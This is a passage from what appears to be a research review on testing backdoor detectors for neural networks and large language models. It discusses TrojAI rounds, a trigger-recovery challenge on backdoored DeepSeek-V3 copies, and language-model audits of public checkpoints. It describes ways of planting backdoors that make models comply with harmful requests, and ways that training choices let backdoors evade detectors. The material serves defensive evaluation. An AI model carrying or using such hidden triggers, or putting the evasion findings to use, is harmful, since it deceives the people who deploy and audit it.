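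Heavy training left little gradient around the trigger for a search to follow, and it moved the weights far from those of the models used to train the weight classifier. After light training the gradient was still useful, but the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so a detector that reached the trigger might not flag it.

Even with standard training, PICCOLO, which had done best on the TrojAI models, missed almost all the backdoored models on one of the two datasets. In these comparisons, Yan and colleagues used one small model and scored only the backdoored versions, so the results don't show how false alarms would change. They also don't show whether training strength moves a backdoor to other layers. It might, since Zhuang and colleagues found that the number of critical layers in ResNet18 depended on the learning rate.

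Attackers who know how a detector works can weaken it deliberately, a possibility that Bulut leaves untested.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

Finding the trigger is harder than flagging the model, and the difficulty depends heavily on the type of trigger. In a 2024 competition, the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and asked entrants to produce pictures of the triggers. A hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe an entry from TrojAI's test team that came second on average. The people shown its pictures recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time, but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time.

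The texture caused the planted behaviour on every image. A fork in the picture caused it only 31% of the time, yet 85% of participants recognised the fork, so a weak backdoor can have an easily recovered trigger. These figures cover the 12 backdoors whose triggers the organisers had revealed in advance, so the test was only partly blind.

In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, but they are unusually critical of the resulting models. Fine-tuning made the models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks and changed their scores on a truthfulness test by between −7.5 and +10 points, so an ordinary audit might have rejected them before anyone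 looked for a backdoor.

They assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They argue that any model contains countless phrases that act like triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes the model answer in Spanish. Without some idea of the harmful behaviour, an auditor can't tell which of these phrases matter.

Even with that knowledge, looking inside the models helped little. The researchers measured the size of the direction that represents refusal at every layer, but the sizes were too similar in the backdoored and clean versions to serve as a detector, even though some of the backdoors worked by removing refusals. A scan of more than 12,000 candidate strings found the planted trigger in most of the models, but many other strings also removed refusals, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

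A standard gradient search never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did a version that also tried to change the refusal direction. Both found general jailbreaks instead. A third method measured how sharply each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison may favour the third method because it scans the vocabulary for candidates, while the other two have to construct a string. An auditor who doesn't know the attacker's goal would probably do worse than 42%.

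### Jane Street's challenge

The trading firm Jane Street ran a challenge in 2026 that was closer to a real audit. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion parameters, and told participants only that each copy would behave dramatically differently when prompted in a particular way. Participants received the weights and could send prompts and read activations through an online service. They also received a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

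Two participants describe their attempt in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post unrelated to the similarly titled paper on attention heads. They first sent the three large models a wide range of prompts, which revealed nothing of interest. A more promising approach was to compare the warm-up model with the public model it came from, which showed that only the MLP weights differed. They then exaggerated the difference by a factor $\alpha$:

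$$W_{\alpha} = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{backdoored}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

With a suitable exaggeration factor, the model wrote out the golden ratio in words even when given an empty prompt. A gradient search for prompts that would make the unexaggerated model do the same found several that mentioned pi and digits.

Another participant found the golden ratio in the same way. As that participant understood the organisers' later explanation, the true trigger was a request for pi to a particular number of decimal places. Requests for the digits of other numbers also activated the backdoor. Both participants found the planted behaviour and the general subject of the trigger, but not the exact trigger.

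In the three large models, the weight comparison showed that only three attention matrices in each layer had changed. It was less useful for choosing a layer. The changes were mainly in an early group (layers 0 to 7) and a late one (layers 48 to 60). In all three models the largest change was in layer 0, and the closest vocabulary match to that change was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Since this was the same for three different backdoors, it probably reflects how the organisers trained the models and not what any one backdoor does.

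The two participants eventually proposed that the backdoors make the models repeat "ODE", "Secret" and "REF" respectively, and found strings of mostly unrelated tokens that cause this. As sensible controls, they also searched for one model's word in another model, and for each of the words in the original DeepSeek-V3, and found no comparable strings. They were still unsure of their answers, especially for the first two models.

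The other participant reached a different answer for the first model. The words that best matched the changes in layers 3, 4 and 5 often contained the letter O, so the participant tried grids of O's and dots. The model then simulated Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The second model did not do this with the same prompt. If the first model has only one planted behaviour, at least one of the two answers is wrong or incomplete. Neither account includes the organisers' solution for the large models.

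Reading activations helped neither side much. The two participants also tried the yes-or-no probe that Anthropic had used on its sleeper agents. Strange but harmless strings scored about as well on it as real triggers did. An investigator who tested only the real triggers would not have noticed this.

### Planted triggers that have no effect

A benchmark may also label a model as backdoored when its trigger doesn't work. Antoun and colleagues found, for example, that the German trigger in the Apertus models was unreliable. The Apertus developers had put only 50 conversations with the trigger into the pretraining data, repeated twice, far fewer than the samples used for each Gaperon trigger. If a benchmark labelled Apertus as backdoored because of its training data, a detector could lose points for correctly finding nothing.

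Software around a model can also remove the trigger before the model reads it. One researcher measured this by putting marker strings into conversations and checking whether they survived common ways of shortening a long prompt. Half of the 916,200 trials had no marker, as a control. When the software kept only the most recent tokens, a marker at the start of the conversation survived in 21% of trials and one at the end in 94%. If the trigger was removed, someone who looked only at the model's output would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had failed to respond or that the detector had missed it.

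The experiment did not test any backdoored models, and its limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens are short by current standards. It therefore shows how a test can go wrong, but not how many published failures have this cause. Recording the exact tokens that reach the model would prevent the mistake. The same mistake can affect localisation, because an average over "triggered" activations is misleading if some prompts have lost their trigger.

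### Auditing public checkpoints

Few studies measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on the varied models that people download. Bulut cites one audit of 103 public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), reported by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *Lazare, veni foras*. They also made 114 backdoored checkpoints by editing a few neurons in the last MLP of three models. They gave each checkpoint separately to two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. The auditors had no clean version to compare it with and no information about the trigger or the backdoor's location.

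| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 public | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 public | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra had a low false positive rate, about 1%, but it never classified any checkpoint as clean, so a buyer would have learned almost nothing from it about whether a model was safe to use. Opus gave a verdict in nearly every case, but classified 41% of the edited checkpoints as clean.

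Many of the 114 edited checkpoints are also similar to one another. There are 19 versions for each of six combinations of model and trigger type, and most differ only in training settings. The public models are the more independent half of the test, although the researchers can't be sure that all of them are free of other backdoors.

In Bulut's earlier pilot study, a language model detected backdoors far more reliably when it had a clean model for comparison. Shown 17 pairs of fine-tuned models, one clean and one backdoored, it picked the backdoored one every time. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. It often noticed the changed output but did not call it a backdoor without finding the trigger.

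Zeng and colleagues also built a conventional detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last MLP. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 public ones, all held out from its training. They divided the checkpoints at random, so versions of the same model and trigger type could be in both the training and test sets. The detector also examines only the layer they had edited, so the result doesn't show whether it would detect a backdoor elsewhere.

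### Which tests scored location

Almost all of these tests would give full marks to a detector that had no idea where the backdoor was.

| Test | Who made the backdoors | What was scored |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI detection rounds | Separate test team | Ranking backdoored models above clean ones |
| 2024 image competition | Organisers | Whether people recognised the trigger |
| Yan and colleagues | The researchers, for detectors designed by others | Flagging the model |
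| Hughes and colleagues | The same researchers | Recovering the trigger |
| Jane Street's challenge | Organisers | Finding the trigger |
| Zeng and colleagues, main audit | The same researchers | Verdict on the model |

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built comes closest to giving a location, because it calculates a score for every neuron in the last MLP. Each neuron there has two weight vectors that determine how active it becomes, $w^g_n$ and $w^u_n$, and one that determines what it writes, $w^d_n$. One of the five measurements looks for a neuron whose vectors are unusually long or short:

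$$s = \max_n \left| z\left(\log\|w^g_n\| + \log\|w^u_n\| + \log\|w^d_n\|\right) \right|$$

Here $z$ standardises the sum against the other neurons in the layer. The neuron with the highest score is a natural candidate for an edited neuron, but the researchers checked only whether the method classified the whole checkpoint correctly, not whether that neuron was one of those edited.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a related test would find exactly the edited neurons. The test flags a neuron when the product of the three lengths exceeds a threshold, and one condition is that no unedited neuron exceeds it. This condition may often fail in practice. A classifier using only the measurement above flagged 45% of the public checkpoints in the test set, which suggests that unusual neurons are common in clean models.

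In a preliminary audit, the language model Claude Opus 5 examined one backdoored checkpoint and identified all seven edited neurons and part of the planted output. However, an example in its instructions named a neuron in the last layer that happened to be one of the seven. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the audit therefore did not test whether the model could find the location without a hint. In a second session with the same instructions, Claude examined the unedited version of the checkpoint and mistook an ordinary activation pattern for tampering.

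## What a benchmark score implies for real models

A benchmark's error rates describe the models in its test set. When a detector flags a model, the probability that the model is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are among the models the user checks.

### From error rates to precision

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate (the same as recall) and FPR for the false positive rate. Of all the models that a detector examines, a share $\pi\,\text{TPR}$ are backdoored and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$ are clean and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

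$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The reviewer in Bulut's main test flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, for a TPR of 85.1% and an FPR of 2.19%. If a company used this reviewer on 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, it would flag about 85 of the backdoored models and 217 of the clean ones, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with an FPR of 4.07%, the 95% upper confidence bound from Bulut's data.

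| Share of models backdoored | Precision | Precision if FPR is 4.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% (Bulut's test set) | 85% | 75% |
| 10% | 81% | 70% |
| 1% | 28% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 2.1% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In his example, 20 of the million log records produced each day come from intruders. Even a detector that catches all of them needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% at the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

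The same is true of rare backdoors. If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, catching all of them instead of 85% would raise the precision of Bulut's reviewer only from 3.7% to 4.4%. Reducing its false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 85% would raise precision to 46%, but such a low rate may be hard to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

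ROC-AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Bulut's reviewer has a ROC-AUC of 0.968 whether its precision is 85% or 4%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events. But precision on the test set is only useful if the test set has a realistic mix of models. Similarly, medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately can't directly estimate how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill, as *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, 2016) points out.

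A detector with 28% precision can still be useful for screening. With a base rate of 1 in 100, only about 1 in 650 of the models that Bulut's reviewer passes would be backdoored. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 94% of the models that failed both would be backdoored, compared with 28% of those that failed the first. Repeating the review wouldn't achieve this, so the second test has to use different evidence. When Bulut had 31 of the pages reviewed twice, the verdict was the same every time.

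### What small samples allow

In Bulut's small check on a larger model, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Taken literally, these rates give a precision of 100% at any base rate. To see what else the data allow, one can ask how bad the true rates could be if a result this good would still occur 5% of the time:

$$(1-\text{FPR})^{27} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{FPR} = 10.5\%, \qquad \text{TPR}^{9} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{TPR} = 71.7\%$$

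If both rates were that bad, precision would be 6% at a base rate of 1 in 100. They probably aren't both that bad, but a test on 36 models can't rule out either one. When a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean models, the upper bound on its false positive rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000.

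The usual error bar gives no warning of this. Its width is proportional to the standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which is zero when the observed rate $\hat p$ is 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that these error bars are too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 test questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With no false alarms in 27 models and all rates equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian upper bound is 10.1%, close to the figure above.

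All these calculations assume that the models are independent. But the 36 models in Bulut's check came from only three random seeds, and models with the same seed shared training data. In follow-up tests on these models, the reviewer made three errors, all on models that shared a seed. In the extreme case where models with the same seed always succeed or fail together, nine hits provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, and the true detection rate could be as low as 37%.

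### Chance hits when searching for a layer

Searching for a location adds another source of error, because the investigator tests many places at once. Suppose someone tests each of a model's 32 layers for a difference between triggered and clean prompts and accepts any result with $p < 0.05$. If there is nothing to find and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} = 81\%$$

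Transformer layers share the residual stream, so they aren't independent. The chance of at least one false hit is therefore lower than it would be for independent layers, but a false hit in one layer is likely to appear in its neighbours too, which makes it look more convincing. Testing each of the 32 layers at a significance threshold of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, keeps the overall chance of a false hit to at most 5%, however the layers are related.

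*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study whose researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT with random weights. Activations in several layers correlated with the sentiment of film reviews (positive or negative), and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

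Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations in that example, but a probe's success is harder to interpret. Even a random network's activations depend on the words in its input, so the probe's score has to be higher than its score on a randomised network, not just higher than 0.5.

Choosing the best layer and scoring it on the same prompts also inflates the result. With 20 triggered and 20 clean prompts and no real signal, a single layer's ROC-AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.69, and the best of 1,024 independent attention heads about 0.80. Scoring the chosen layer on new prompts removes this bias. Arp and colleagues call the use of test data in developing a method "data snooping", and found it at least partly present in 73% of 30 security papers.

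A lenient scoring rule makes chance hits more common. If a benchmark on a 32-layer model accepts any answer within two layers of the truth, five layers usually count as correct, and a random guess succeeds about 16% of the time. If a method may name three layers, its guesses can cover 15 of the 32, which raises the chance of success to 47%. If four widely spaced layers carry the backdoor and finding any one of them counts, a single random guess with the same tolerance succeeds 62.5% of the time.

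Random guessing may also be too weak a baseline. Suppose the true layers in a benchmark are spread evenly over layers 11 to 20. A method that ignores the model and always answers "layer 15" would be within two layers of the correct one half the time.

Researchers who locate faults in ordinary software often avoid a fixed tolerance. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) has each method rank all the statements in a program, then divides the rank of the faulty one by the number of statements. A method that ranked the true layer fourth of 32 would score 0.125, while random ranking would average about 0.52. When a fault involves several statements, the paper reports separate scores for finding one of them, half of them and all of them, which would also suit backdoors that occupy several layers.

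The precision formula also applies within a model. If 10 of 1,024 heads carry a backdoor and a test finds 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it flags about 60 heads, and only 15% of those carry the backdoor. Errors in detection and location also combine. If a detector with 28% precision names an acceptable layer in 60% of the backdoored models it flags, only 17% of its warnings identify both a backdoored model and an acceptable layer.

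### Many models from few recipes

So far the error rates have stayed the same from the benchmark to real use, but they depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Call the combination of trigger type, planted behaviour, share of poisoned data and training settings a recipe. If a benchmark has $R$ recipes with $m$ models each, the standard error of its average detection rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Rm}}$$

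where $\tau$ is how much the true detection rate varies between recipes (its standard deviation), and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between models with the same recipe. Adding models reduces only the second term.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoors from half of all recipes and 35% from the rest, so its overall rate is 65% and $\tau$ is 0.30. A benchmark of 100 models from one recipe will give a score of about 95% or about 35%, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. A benchmark of ten models from each of ten recipes also has 100 models, but its standard error is 10 points. An error bar calculated only from the 100 models of one recipe would be a few points wide, because it leaves out the variation between recipes.

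Bulut's detection rates range from 88% for one redirect to zero for LoRA adapters. The unweighted average across the main redirect, the four other backdoors and the adapters is 47%. Equal weights are arbitrary, since nobody knows which recipes attackers will use, but 47% is at least as reasonable an estimate as 85% for an unknown backdoor. At a 47% detection rate, with the same false positive rate and a base rate of 1 in 100, precision would fall from 28% to 18%, and the detector would miss more than half of the backdoors.

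A large benchmark can cover a narrow range of training settings. Yan and colleagues describe a TrojAI competition with 420 language models and 197 trigger phrases, in which the testers poisoned 1% to 10% of the training data and used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004. Yan and colleagues evaded detectors with two training settings outside these ranges, one that used a higher learning rate and another that used a lower learning rate and poisoned less of the data.

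False positive rates may not carry over either. One of Bulut's scripts wrongly flagged 8% of clean models in the main test. With the same threshold, it flagged 17 of the 27 clean models in the check on a larger model from the same family.

A detector can also learn how researchers assembled the test set. Arp and colleagues trained malware detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play too, one detector found 85% of the malware instead of 96%, and another found 73% instead of 88%. Google Play's web address had been one of the strongest signs of a harmless app. A backdoor detector could make a similar mistake if the clean and backdoored models were trained with different settings.

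Benchmarks also tend to leave out difficult cases. In medicine, studies that compare clearly ill patients with very healthy volunteers make a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated performance about threefold. TrojAI's test team and Bulut likewise left out backdoors that did not work reliably.

### What synthetic tests are good for

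A synthetic test can refute a method even if it can't show that the method works in practice, so low scores on BDefects4NN are more informative than high ones. Synthetic tests also let researchers change one thing at a time. In part of Bulut's study, each backdoored model had a clean partner whose training data differed only in the answers to prompts with the trigger phrase, and nobody could find such a pair among public models.

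Standard test sets also make comparisons fairer. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers had been testing new defences under such different conditions that their results were hard to compare. It reports tests of 16 defences against 12 attacks, all run with the same code, in 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting.

The best method on planted backdoors may not be the best on real ones. Pearson and colleagues found a similar problem with software faults. They repeated ten published comparisons of fault-finding methods on 2,995 artificial faults, and seven held up. On 310 real faults from the same programs, none did. Four were reversed, and the other six showed no significant difference. Most of the artificial faults in earlier studies were small changes inserted by a tool or a researcher, while real faults often involve several statements or missing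 code. These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors. TrojAI, *BackdoorBench* and BDefects4NN contain only backdoors that researchers planted, so they can't be used to compare how methods perform on planted and real ones.

### A validation procedure

The following steps would make a benchmark result more informative about real models.

1. Fix the claim and the scoring rule before building the test set. The claim should specify whether the method finds readable, causal or altered layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists measuring one thing and claiming another as a separate kind of error. Bulut decided in advance that success meant catching at least 75% of the backdoored models and flagging at most 9 of the 320 clean ones.

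2. Hold out whole recipes, preferably ones that someone else has chosen, and set all thresholds without them. One of Bulut's scripts caught 15 of the 47 backdoored models with a threshold chosen beforehand, but 40 with one chosen on the test set.

3. Train clean models in the same way as the backdoored ones, including some that see the same unusual words without learning a hidden rule. Then check that this control tests what it should. Bulut trained 736 clean models on data that contained the backdoor's telltale word, but the word appeared on only 2 of the pages that the reviewer read. Their low false positive rate therefore says little about whether the reviewer can tell a harmless word from a backdoor.

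4. Include false triggers, both in the training data with normal answers and in the prompts used to compare layers, to rule out layers that only recognise an unusual phrase.

5. Run the whole search on cases with nothing to find. For a probe, researchers can shuffle the labels "triggered" and "clean", search all the layers again and record the best score. If the real score beats those from 20 shuffles, the $p$-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, and needs no further correction for the number of layers. Researchers should also run the search on clean and randomised models, and report how often a random layer or a fixed guess would count as correct.

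6. Choose the layer on one set of prompts and intervene there on another. The same kind of intervention, with as much freedom to change the model, should work less well at random layers, and the model should give normal answers again instead of merely losing the planted behaviour. If several layers pass this test, researchers should report all of them.

7. Give results for each recipe, with intervals that suit small samples and allow for models that share a seed or training data. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for such groups gives poor intervals when there are few data, and recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

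8. Ask someone who knows the method to plant backdoors that evade it. Arp and colleagues consider this a mandatory part of security research, because real attackers adapt.

9. State the assumed base rate and give precision for several values of it. For rare diseases, *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* recommends sampling patients and controls from one well-defined group of people suspected of having the disease, which makes it possible to estimate how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. The equivalent for backdoors might be every fine-tuned model that a company received in a year. But doctors can use a more reliable test to establish who was really ill, and there is no such test for backdoors. Reese and colleagues warn that even after a repair, defenders can't be certain that a model is clean. For now, any base rate is an assumption.
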